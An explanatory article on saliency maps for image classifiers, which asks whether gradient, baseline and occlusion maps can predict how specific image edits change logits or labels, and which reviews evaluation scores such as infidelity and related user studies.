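# Can a saliency map predict how an image edit will change a classifier's output?

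## What a saliency map is and what it is said to show about edits

A saliency map is an image-sized grid of scores for how important each pixel or region of a picture is to the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures to categories. It usually appears as a heatmap over the picture, with bright or warm colours where the scores are high. Each method for computing a map uses its own definition of "important". Vision scientists also use the term for a different kind of map, which shows where people's eyes settle first.

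Many people use a saliency map to predict how an edit to an image would change the classifier's output. If the map highlights a dog's face, they expect that changing the face will alter the output and that changing the grass won't. An edit here means a change with a specified region, new content and size. Anyone who can run the classifier can check the prediction by making the edit and comparing the two outputs.

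### From pixels to a label

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, commonly between 0 and 255. The classifier is a long calculation on those numbers. During training, a program adjusts its parameters to make its outputs match the labels on a large set of example photographs as closely as possible.

Much of the research on saliency maps concerns convolutional networks, or convnets. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes an early one. Its input is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. The first layer slides 96 filters, each 7 pixels square, across the crop and computes how strongly each patch matches each filter. The network then replaces negative results with zero, keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and passes the resulting grids, called feature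 maps, to the next layer, which applies its own filters. Zeiler and Fergus examined what activated each layer and found corners and coloured edges at the second, textures such as mesh at the third, parts such as dogs' faces at the fourth, and whole objects at the fifth. The last layers combine all of this into one number for each of 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs.

That number is the logit, the classifier's raw score for a class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The label is the class with the highest score, and a label flip is a change of label.

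Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph logits of 6 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and 1 for "fox". The probabilities are about 88 per cent, 12 per cent and under 1 per cent. An edit that lowers the dog logit by 1 reduces the probability of "dog" to 72 per cent, and the label stays the same. Another edit might raise the cat logit to 7 and leave the dog logit unchanged. The probability of "dog" then drops to 27 per cent and the label changes to "cat", which a saliency map of the dog logit would not predict.

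### Kinds of saliency map

A gradient map uses the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel's value changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for all pixels, so the maps are quick to compute, but they tend to look speckled. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) mentions a remedy from 2017, SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the photograph.

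Other methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, compare the photograph with a baseline, which is a reference image or set of images, such as an all-black picture or a blurred copy. They divide the difference between the classifier's scores for the photograph and the baseline among the pixels. The score that a method gives to a pixel or region is its attribution, which for these methods is a share of that difference and can be negative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) justifies the comparison by noting that the classifier's score can rise on the way from the baseline to the photograph and level off before reaching it. The derivative at the photograph is then zero, even for a pixel that caused the whole rise.

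A region heatmap scores areas instead of single pixels. Grad-CAM, a widely used example, combines the feature maps of a late convolutional layer using weights that depend on the class, then stretches the small result over the whole image, so the map is coarse. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) sorts 57 papers on this family of methods into eight groups and traces the family from convnets to transformers, the architecture of many newer vision models.

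The most direct way to make a saliency map is to cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the label changed to "tennis ball", an object still visible in the photograph. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to the text on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. Even within one network, the part of an image that most activates a feature need not be the part that most affects the output when covered.

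Maps of this last kind are perturbation-based explanations, which are made by changing parts of the image and recording how the output responds. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the image that the classifier assigns to a different class, shown beside the original. It gives the viewer an actual edit instead of a set of scores. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes locating the evidence for a prediction from finding an input change that can alter the prediction.

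### Where the claim about edits comes from

Saliency maps have been read as guides to edits since the first gradient maps for convnets. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) begins with an imaginary classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Changing a pixel by one unit changes this score by the pixel's weight, so the size of the weight measures the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it near any one image. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel values. Simonyan and colleagues therefore ranked pixels by the size of the derivative, and they interpreted large derivatives as marking the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most".

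This is a fairly exact claim about edits. It ranks pixels by how much a given amount of change to each would move the score of one class, but it does not cover whether the label would change. Simonyan and colleagues also took the absolute value of each derivative and kept only the largest value across the three colour channels, so a viewer of their map cannot tell whether a pixel should become lighter or darker, or in which colour.

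Their experiments tested whether the maps could locate objects, since they expected the high-scoring pixels to lie on the object. They entered the 2013 ImageNet competition with a network that put the correct class first on about 60 per cent of validation photographs. They used each map as the starting point for outlining the object, then drew a box around the outline. The error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winning entry, which, unlike theirs, was trained on location labels. This is respectable evidence that gradient maps carry information about where objects are. However, they report no experiment in which they changed the high-scoring pixels and measured the score. Their claim follows from the definition of a derivative if the change is small enough, but they did not examine how small it has to be in a deep network, or whether any edit a person would want to make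 is small enough.

The idea had already been used outside image recognition. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explained a classifier's decision about a single case by the gradient of the class probability, keeping the signs. In one example, which classifies irises by four measurements of the flower, the gradients showed that slightly larger petals would make the classifier more likely to label an *Iris setosa* as *Iris versicolor*, while slightly smaller petals would do the same for an *Iris virginica*. A map of absolute values would have marked the petals in both cases without showing whether they should be larger or smaller. The paper also had in mind chemists who modify a promising compound in the hope of improving its properties and want to know which modification is worth trying.

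Later accounts state the claim more loosely. The online textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* says that gradient-only methods, in which it includes Grad-CAM, tell us "whether a change in a pixel would change the prediction". This drops the limit to small changes, and readers may take "prediction" to mean the label. Specialists are more cautious. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) accepts that saliency methods are good sanity checks on a model but finds that they offer little insight a person could act on. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes written with an AI model, lists saliency maps and Grad-CAM on its contents page, followed by a section on whether such maps track what the model uses.

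### Three meanings of "important"

Part of the trouble is that "important" covers at least three different facts about a pixel or region:

- A small change here would move the score. Gradient maps measure this.
- This pixel accounts for part of the difference between the photograph's score and a baseline's.
- Covering this region lowers the score.

A classifier might label a photograph of a black cat with green eyes, asleep on a cream sofa, as "cat" with high confidence. The cat's face may well be dim on the gradient map because of saturation, which *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes. Once there is plenty of evidence for a class, the score flattens out, and slight changes to the pixels that supply the evidence hardly move it. The brightest spot might instead be a blurred part of the outline where the tail meets a dark cushion.

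With an all-black baseline, the black fur's share of the gap is close to zero because its pixels match the baseline. The credit goes to the eyes and the pale sofa around the cat. The same 2020 article shows this effect in a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts stay dark on the map although they make up much of the animal.

Finally, if we slide a grey square over the photograph, the score drops most when the square hides the head. Hiding one ear may barely change the score, because the other ear and the rest of the face are still visible.

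In the invented cat example, one map highlights the edge of the tail, another the sofa and the eyes, and the last the head. All of them can be correct because each measures something different. Only the grey-square test is useful to someone who wants to know what happens when the cat's head is removed, and its result may not hold if a cushion covers the head instead.

Simple arithmetic produces the same split. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) imagine a model of a person's capital in ten years' time. The person has $100,000 in one investment, where each dollar becomes $1.05, and $1,000 in another, where each dollar becomes $10. The next dollar should go into the second investment, yet the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000. The ranking therefore depends on whether the question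 is about the next dollar or the final total. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the units differ too, since sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input, whereas a contribution is an amount of output. For the same reason, plain gradients are unsuitable for stating how much a feature contributed to a prediction, according to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024).

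In the investment model, a contribution measured against a baseline of zero equals the loss from removing the investment. In a deep network the two differ because pixels interact. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from an image of a handwritten zero, following the ranking from each map. The ranking from covering single pixels changed the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients changed it more. Pixels that matter little one at a time can matter a good deal together, and a map with one number per pixel cannot record those combined effects. Ancona and colleagues also proved, for five methods including these two, that the attributions of a set of pixels add up to the effect of removing the set, for sets of every size, only if the model behaves like a weighted sum.

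Saliency maps of real photographs can be puzzling. In the chapter *Saliency Maps*, the convnet VGG-16 labels a picture of a dog beside a book "greyhound" with a probability of 35 per cent. The gradient map marks the dog and some patches around the book, while Grad-CAM marks only the area of the book. The chapter concludes that nobody knows which parts of the picture the network used. It is easier to find out what a particular edit does, since one can cover the book and run the network again.

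*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field has no agreed purpose for these maps, and it separates the question "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?". The distinction matters for predicting label flips, because a flip depends on how the edit changes the gap between the leading class and its rival. Covering a patch of fur, for example, could lower the logits of both breeds by the same amount and leave the label unchanged.

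In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from the effect of an intervention, which is the change in the prediction when somebody alters a feature from outside, as an image edit does. They consider confusion between the two a major source of misreading where the stakes are high. They recommend publishing a heatmap with its assumptions, especially what it compares the input with and what it treats as a missing feature.

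### Who relies on such predictions

Developers are the most obvious users of saliency maps. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of photographs to find out whether their network recognised the object or merely its surroundings. Developers still worry about shortcuts, which are features that happen to accompany a class in the training photographs but aren't part of the object. A developer who sees a map highlight a watermark predicts that removing the watermark will lower the score. A gradient map is weak support for that prediction because it describes the effect of slight changes, not of removal.

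A person whose photograph an automated check has rejected needs a change they can make that will flip the label. Gradients are more useful to researchers looking for adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image that disrupt the output. Ancona and colleagues name this as a practical use for gradients.

A supplier may show a buyer a heatmap that highlights only the patient's lung, not the hospital's printed marker, and conclude that the marker has no influence on the classifier's output. To judge this claim, the buyer can ask what kind of map it is and request the classifier's scores for the same scans with the marker painted out.

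## Defining an edit and measuring its effect

A buyer who asks for scans with the hospital's marker painted out still has choices to make. The paint could be black or the average grey of the scan, and it could cover only the letters or the whole corner. The supplier could report the change in a logit, or only whether any diagnosis changed. A prediction from a saliency map may hold under some of these choices and fail under others, so nobody can call it right or wrong until four things are fixed:

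- the region, meaning which pixels change
- the new content that goes there
- the size of the change, meaning how far the pixel values move
- the output watched: a logit, a probability or a label flip

A two-pixel model shows why the new content matters. Suppose the score is the second pixel's value plus twice the first's, and the first pixel is 0.1 and the second is 0.8. Setting the first pixel to black (zero) lowers the score by 0.2, while setting the second to black lowers it by 0.8. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, while brightening the second by the same amount raises it by 0.1. The second pixel therefore matters more for blackening and the first for brightening, although the model is the same.

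Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for models that are weighted sums in *Back to the Baseline*. Integrated gradients and other maps that take the pixel's own value into account rank pixels best when the edits set them to zero, and the plain gradient ranks them best when the edits add random noise. They also ranked more than 15 methods on ResNet50, a convnet, by how fast its score fell as they replaced the highlighted pixels, and the ranking changed depending on what they replaced the pixels with. The new content can itself be evidence for a class. For most kinds of replacement content they tried, the network still confidently assigned a class to images made up entirely of that content.

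### The bus and the truck

The choice of output can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a photograph a logit of 3.0 for "bus" and 1.8 for "truck". Edit A lowers the bus logit by 1.0 and leaves the truck logit unchanged. Edit B lowers the bus logit by 0.7 and raises the truck logit by 0.7.

| | Bus logit | Truck logit | Bus minus truck | Probability of "bus" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
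| Original | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 77% | bus |
| After edit A | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 55% | bus |
| After edit B | 2.3 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 45% | truck |

A map for the bus logit correctly ranks edit A above edit B by their effect on that logit, but only B flips the label. The gap between the two logits is 1.2, and A shrinks it by 1.0 while B shrinks it by 1.4. A map of the gap is therefore more useful for predicting flips.

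With only two classes, a map of the probability of "bus" would also rank B first, because that probability depends only on the gap. With more classes, it no longer depends only on the gap, because an edit can spread probability from "bus" over "van", "tram" and "ambulance" without any of them overtaking it.

Researchers have proposed scores for how well a map explains why a classifier ranks one class above another. Elisha and colleagues object that one of these scores relies on a threshold that assumes many pixels in the map have a value of exactly zero, which is often untrue of maps for transformers.

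### Running the classifier on the edited image

Once the user has specified the edit and the output, running the classifier on the edited image gives the true answer. So a saliency map is useful as a predictor only when the user can't do this, or can't do it often enough.

Some users have no access to the model. The person with the rejected photograph, for instance, may see an explanation but be unable to submit hundreds of variants. In other cases the edit hasn't been made yet, as when a bus company wants to know whether a new colour scheme would cause a traffic camera to misclassify its buses. A digital mock-up helps, but only to the extent that it resembles the painted bus.

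The remaining obstacle is the number of candidate edits. A crop of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16, so covering them one at a time requires 196 runs of the classifier, which takes little compute. But there are 19,110 pairs of patches and more than 1.2 million sets of three, even with only one kind of new content.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, calculated how many model runs are needed for a guaranteed answer about a ten-pixel watermark. They assumed a model whose output can't change faster than its input, and asked whether changing the pixels by 5 per cent could move the output by more than 1 per cent. Roughly 20,000 runs would detect this sensitivity over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. This is a worst case, and they note that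 their test may be quite inefficient for models with more structure.

### Scoring a map over many edits

One successful prediction may be luck, so a fair test compares predicted and actual effects across many edits. The figures below are invented. They give the fall in the bus logit when a grey square covers each of five parts of a photograph in turn, so a negative number means a rise.

| Part covered | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
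|---|---|---|
| Windows | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Route sign | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Wheels | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Kerb | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Sky | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Sign agreement is the share of edits whose direction of effect is predicted correctly. Here it is four out of five, because the prediction for the kerb was wrong. This score works only for signed maps, and even these can do badly on very simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues considered one-input curves of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, where *a* is a random number. They proved that, for a range of baselines, integrated gradients and SHAP have the opposite sign to the curve's slope between a quarter and half of the time.

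Rank correlation measures how well the map orders the edits by their effect on the output. Spearman's version is 1 for the same order, about 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. The map above swaps the route sign and the wheels, which gives 0.9. Faithfulness correlation, a related score, uses random sets of pixels. It correlates the sum of the attributions in each set with the fall in the output when that set is replaced.

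An ROC curve suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether an edit lowers the logit by more than 0.5. In the example, the edits to the windows and the wheels do. If the user answers "yes" whenever the predicted fall exceeds a cut-off of 0.5, the user catches one of these two edits (the windows) and raises one false alarm (the route sign) out of a possible three. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 catches both, still with one false alarm. The ROC curve plots the share caught against the share of false alarms for every cut-off. A good predictor's curve lies well above the diagonal line that random guessing gives.

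Bilodeau and colleagues drew such curves for small convnets trained on handwritten digits, clothing and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained ten networks, took 20 test images and moved sampled pixels up and down by up to 10 per cent of their range. They asked whether raising the pixel would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the pixel. They tried plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. All the curves for images lay near the diagonal. On some tabular datasets, such as chemical measurements of wine, gradients did much better than guessing.

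This is direct evidence against using these maps to predict how single-pixel edits change the output of small convnets. However, few people want to edit only one pixel, and the experiment didn't test edits to larger regions.

### Infidelity

None of the scores so far penalises errors in the predicted amounts. If every predicted fall in the bus example were twice as large, the signs, the order and the ROC curve would stay the same, but the average squared error would rise from 0.054 to 0.31.

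Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this squared error into a general score, which they called infidelity. It is the mean, over many edits *I*, of

(*I*·φ − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))²

The symbols mean the following:

- *x* is the original image, written as a list of pixel values.
- *I* is the edit, a list of the amounts to subtract from each pixel, with zeros outside the region.
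- *x* − *I* is the edited image.
- *f* is the output watched, so *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*) is the actual fall.
- φ is the map, a list with one attribution per pixel.
- *I*·φ is the predicted fall: multiply each pixel's change by its attribution and add up the results.

A lower score is better, and zero means every prediction was exact. Whoever runs the test must also choose the edits and how often each occurs.

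Suppose an image has two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and its score is *x*₁ + 2*x*₁*x*₂. At the image (1, 0.5), the score is 2 and both derivatives equal 2, so the gradient map is (2, 2). The three edits darken the first pixel by 0.5, the second by 0.5, or both by 0.5.

| Edit *I* | New score | Actual fall | Predicted fall | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
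| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

If the three edits are equally common, the map's infidelity is 0.25 divided by 3, or about 0.083. The map is exact for either pixel alone but wrong for the pair, because the pixels interact. The map (1.5, 1.5) is wrong for both single edits and exact for the pair, yet its infidelity is only 0.042. The best map for this mixture assigns about 1.67 to each pixel and has an infidelity of 0.028.

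Which map scores best thus depends on the choice of edits. Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient map is best for tiny changes to single pixels, and they derived covering maps and SHAP in the same way from other kinds of edit. They also computed a map that minimises infidelity for the removal of square patches. In a test with such patches on CIFAR-10, its infidelity was 2.27, against 5.78 for SHAP and about 16 for both gradients and integrated gradients. It was expected to do well because they had built it for those edits. Sarpong and Commey describe a tension between fidelity at the image itself and fidelity averaged over the surrounding images that the edits produce.

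How to calculate the predicted fall depends on the map's units. For a gradient map, the user multiplies the gradient by the pixel change. Integrated gradients don't need this multiplication, so the user predicts the effect of changing a region to the baseline by adding up the region's attributions. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two types of map separately.

Grad-CAM's scores have no natural unit. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) handles such differences of scale by first multiplying the predictions by the constant that best fits the actual changes. The bus map and its doubled copy would then receive the same score, but the test no longer shows whether a user could have read the sizes of the changes off the map without running the classifier.

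### Why an edit needs a control

A grey square can lower a score simply because the classifier never saw grey squares in training. To separate this effect from the effect of the region, a control edit applies the same kind and size of change where the map predicts little effect. In the bus example, covering the windows lowered the logit by 1.0 and covering the kerb raised it by 0.1, so the presence of a square doesn't explain the fall. Had covering the kerb lowered the logit by 0.9, the result for the windows would have been only weak evidence that the map predicts the effects of edits.

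Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how misleading a test can be without this comparison. They used a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches in the order given by each map and averaged the model's confidence across the removals, so a lower average meant that confidence fell faster. As a control, they removed patches in random order.

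When they painted the patches black, the average was 0.347 for Grad-CAM's order and 0.355 for the random order, and the margins of error overlapped. When they blocked the patches from the transformer's calculations instead, Grad-CAM's average barely changed, to 0.336, but the random order's rose to 0.512. Without the random order for comparison, nobody would have noticed that the black paint caused most of the damage in the first test. The classifier was right on only 57 per cent of the test scans and they tested only one task, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models.

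*Learn to Rank* (2026) builds a control into its score for two vision transformers. It removes the most highlighted regions in one run and the least highlighted in another, and reports the difference. For a rank correlation, a random map can serve as the control. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), which uses tabular data, not images, random attributions gave a correlation of about 0.00, while SHAP averaged about 0.62 on California house prices and 0.20 to 0.35 on wine quality.

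A control edit should match the main edit in more than area. A grey square over a grey road changes the pixels far less than the same square over a painted bus, and may have little effect on the output for that reason alone. It is safer to use several controls, including some that change the pixel values about as much as the main edit does.

### Do the scores agree with one another?

Measures of an explanation's faithfulness often disagree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare infidelity with two scores that use the saliency map only to select features. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing the selected features, and sufficiency is the fall after removing everything else. Shanklin et al. prove that any two of these three scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite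 order.

Suppose that either the wheels or the windows are enough for the classifier to label an image "bus". An explanation that selects only the wheels does well on sufficiency, because the wheels alone keep the score high, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the windows keep the score high after the wheels are removed.

Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the explanations, which don't come with a definite claim about the model. They recommend choosing a score based on how people will use the explanation. For predicting the effect of an edit, this favours infidelity and faithfulness correlation, since both compare a predicted change with the actual change.

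Faithfulness correlation and infidelity don't always agree either. *DocXEval* (2026), a comparison of explanations for models that read documents, found strong correlations among five scores, including faithfulness correlation. Infidelity correlated with none of the other scores and barely differed between explanation methods.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports less negative results. It turns each explanation into a predictor of the model's output and measures the predictor's accuracy on held-out data. Across all datasets and models, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.12 with infidelity, compared with 0.63 with faithfulness correlation. Within a single combination of dataset, model and data split, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.45. The low pooled correlation for infidelity may be partly due to units, because infidelity is measured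 in squared units of the model's output. In the tests by Yeh and colleagues, the gradient map's infidelity was 0.25 on ImageNet and 15.99 on CIFAR-10, but this doesn't mean the map was sixty times better on ImageNet. Infidelity comparisons are safest within one model and one set of edits.

A score can also rank saliency methods in a different order from one image to the next. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) uses Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistent the ranking is. Alpha is 1 if the order never changes and close to 0 if it looks random. When alpha is low, the method that ranks best on average may well rank lower on the next image, which is a problem for anyone who has only one image to edit.

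*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) attributes conflicting findings to inconsistent choices of replacement content, dataset and threshold. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that a deliberately absurd map called Fake-CAM can outscore leading methods on existing measures.

### Do the scores agree with usefulness to people?

Yeh and colleagues found some early signs that maps with low infidelity help people see what a model relies on. They made images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people looked at maps and judged which half the model used. They were right 47 per cent of the time with gradients, 50 per cent with SmoothGrad and 53 per cent with integrated gradients, all close to guessing. They were right 88 per cent of the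 time with the map that minimised infidelity. But Yeh and colleagues had computed that map by removing those same two halves, so it was designed for the question people had to answer.

A larger study, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. It analysed results from 166 graduates in information or communication technology. Each saw one type of saliency map for ResNet50: Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation (a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network). For each of 12 classes, participants looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated what percentage of images in that class the network would classify correctly. They then judged which of six more photographs it would get right.

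Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of seven mathematical measures, including deletion, which measures how far the class probability falls as the highlighted pixels turn black. Participants, however, did better with Grad-CAM. Their estimates of the network's accuracy were off by 18 percentage points on average, against about 20 with Guided Backpropagation and 21 with LIME. They misjudged 37 per cent of the individual photographs with Grad-CAM and about 40 per cent with LIME, while the difference between Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation was too small to be statistically reliable. Trust and satisfaction were similar in all three groups, so participants' opinions did not show which map helped them most.

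Kares and colleagues also checked whether people made better estimates for classes whose maps had better scores. Better deletion scores accompanied better estimates in the Guided Backpropagation and LIME groups. But in the LIME group, better scores for insertion, which restores the highlighted pixels to a blurred copy of the image, accompanied worse estimates. These associations rest on only 12 classes. The display may also have affected the estimates, because Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph while Guided Backpropagation had no photograph behind it. Participants predicted whether the network would be correct, not what an edit would do, so the study provides only indirect evidence about edits.

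*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also found that deletion, insertion and a correlation score poorly predicted a measure of how much maps help people in practice. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that automated scores for counterfactual explanations matched people's ratings only weakly, and that statistical models combining several scores often predicted the ratings less well as more scores were added.

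## Predicting small edits from a gradient map

Anyone who has a gradient map with its signs and units can calculate a prediction for a planned edit. Let *x* be the original image, *d* the list of amounts that the edit adds to the pixel values, and ∇*f*(*x*) the list of derivatives of the score *f* at *x*. The prediction is

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + ∇*f*(*x*)·*d*

The last term is the predicted change. It works like *I*·φ in the infidelity formula, except that *I* is subtracted and *d* is added. The prediction is first-order, meaning it uses only first derivatives. It is reliable if the edit is small enough, but the map doesn't show how small that is.

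### Signs, colours and units

Suppose two grey pixels have derivatives of +2 and −3. Brightening both by 0.1 has a predicted effect of 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.1. Brightening the first and darkening the second by the same amount gives +0.5, and doing the reverse gives −0.5. All three edits change the same pixels by the same amount, so you can't distinguish their effects using a map of absolute values. The map shows only that each predicted effect is between −0.5 and +0.5.

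That limit is useful for dark regions of the map. If the absolute derivatives over the sky add up to very little, a slight change to the sky should have little effect, whatever its direction. Bright regions are harder to interpret. In a patch of 50 by 50 grey pixels where half the derivatives are +0.01 and half are −0.01, brightening every pixel by one level has a predicted effect of zero, but brightening the pixels with positive derivatives and darkening the others, each by one level, has a predicted effect of 25. Attackers build adversarial examples from patterns of this kind. Lightening a shadow or repainting a door mostly changes neighbouring pixels in the same direction, so much of the speckle's predicted effect cancels out.

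The effects of changes to different colour channels can also cancel. If the pixels of a blue car have derivatives of +0.02 for both red and blue, adding 20 to red and subtracting 20 from blue has a predicted effect of zero, although the car is bright on the map. The maps of Simonyan and colleagues don't show this cancellation because they keep only one absolute value per pixel.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give reasons for dropping the signs. A white ball on a dark background can have positive derivatives where a dark ball on a bright background has negative ones, and they found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet. They also recommend capping the highest values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. These steps help a viewer find the ball, but taking absolute values removes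 the direction of the effect, and capping understates the largest derivatives. *Does Explainability Transfer?* goes further and rescales every absolute map to run from 0 to 1, which makes it impossible to calculate a change in logits from the map.

To predict a label flip, the user needs the current gap between two logits and the gradient of that gap, which is one logit's signed gradient map minus the other's. In the bus example, the gap was 1.2. If each level of darkening is predicted to reduce the gap by 0.3, the predicted flip comes at four levels. The map doesn't show the size of the gap, because a constant added at the end of a network can change the score by any amount without changing any derivative, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) show in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*.

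### Saturation and curvature

The prediction can fail even for a classifier whose input is a single pixel *x*. Suppose its score is *f*(*x*) = min(1, *x*), which rises with *x* up to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the derivative is 0, so the predicted effect of every edit is zero. This is correct for any edit that leaves *x* above 1, but setting *x* to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.

This is saturation, which also made the sleeping cat's face dim on its gradient map. A dark area on a gradient map is therefore weak evidence that the classifier would give the same answer without that part of the image.

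Let the score be *f*(*x*) = 4*x*(1 − *x*), which peaks at *x* = 0.5. At *x* = 0.4 the score is 0.96 and the slope is +0.8.

| Amount added to *x* | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.008 | +0.0076 |
| 0.05 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| 0.1 | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| 0.2 | +0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.40 | −0.60 |

Adding 0.5 lowers the score to 0.36, while the first-order prediction is 1.36. Something similar could happen with an underexposed photograph of a bus, where a little brightening brings out the windows but a lot washes them out.

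Both failures have the same cause. The exact change is the slope added up along the whole way from the original to the edited image:

*f*(*x* + *d*) − *f*(*x*) = ∫₀¹ ∇*f*(*x* + *td*)·*d* d*t*

Here *t* runs from 0 (no edit) to 1 (the full edit). The first-order prediction replaces every slope along the path with the slope at the start. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), a paper on choosing input features, uses this formula to bound the prediction's error. If the gradient changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, then at point *t* it differs from its starting value by at most *Lt*‖*d*‖, where ‖*d*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Adding up these differences along the path gives an error of at most *L*‖*d*‖²/2.

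For the curve above, the slope falls by 8 per unit, so the limit is 4*d*². At *d* = 0.5, the limit is 1.0, which equals the error in the last row. For an edit that changes many pixels by the same amount, the limit is proportional to the number of pixels and to the square of the amount. Halving the strength of an edit therefore reduces the limit more than halving its area does.

### The linear pieces of a ReLU network

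Many convnets use a step called ReLU, which replaces negative intermediate results with zero. Srinivas and Fleuret treat such a network as a set of weighted sums, each applying to its own region of the space of possible images. Within one region, every image has the same gradient, so the first-order prediction is exact. Errors arise when the edit moves the image into another region.

The saturation example is a tiny ReLU network, since min(1, *x*) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). It has two straight pieces that meet at *x* = 1. A ReLU network can approximate the curve 4*x*(1 − *x*) by joining its values at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 with straight lines, whose slopes are 3, 1, −1 and −3. As *x* increases from 0.4, a prediction based on the gradient there is exact up to 0.5 and wrong after that. The gradient jumps at each border between pieces, so the error limit that assumes the gradient changes gradually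 doesn't hold across borders. The map also doesn't show how far away the next border is.

In one special case, the first-order prediction holds for a large edit. If a ReLU network adds no constants at any layer, multiplying all pixel values by a positive number *k* multiplies the score by *k*, so the prediction for dimming the whole image is exact all the way to black. Practical networks do add constants, and according to Srinivas and Fleuret, those from standardising a layer's values are often much larger than those the designer put in explicitly.

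### What averaging over noisy copies changes

SmoothGrad, the remedy for speckled maps, averages the gradient maps of *n* noisy copies of the image:

(1/*n*) Σ ∇*f*(*x* + *e*ᵢ)

Each *e*ᵢ is a fresh list of random numbers, one per pixel value, with standard deviation σ. On Inception v3, a convnet trained on ImageNet, Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when σ was 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

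They suspected that the speckle comes from derivatives that fluctuate over very short distances. To illustrate this, they moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy that looked identical and recorded the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel. The derivatives varied widely, although the network classified every image correctly. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives the same reason for smoothing and adds that such jumps are especially likely in ReLU networks.

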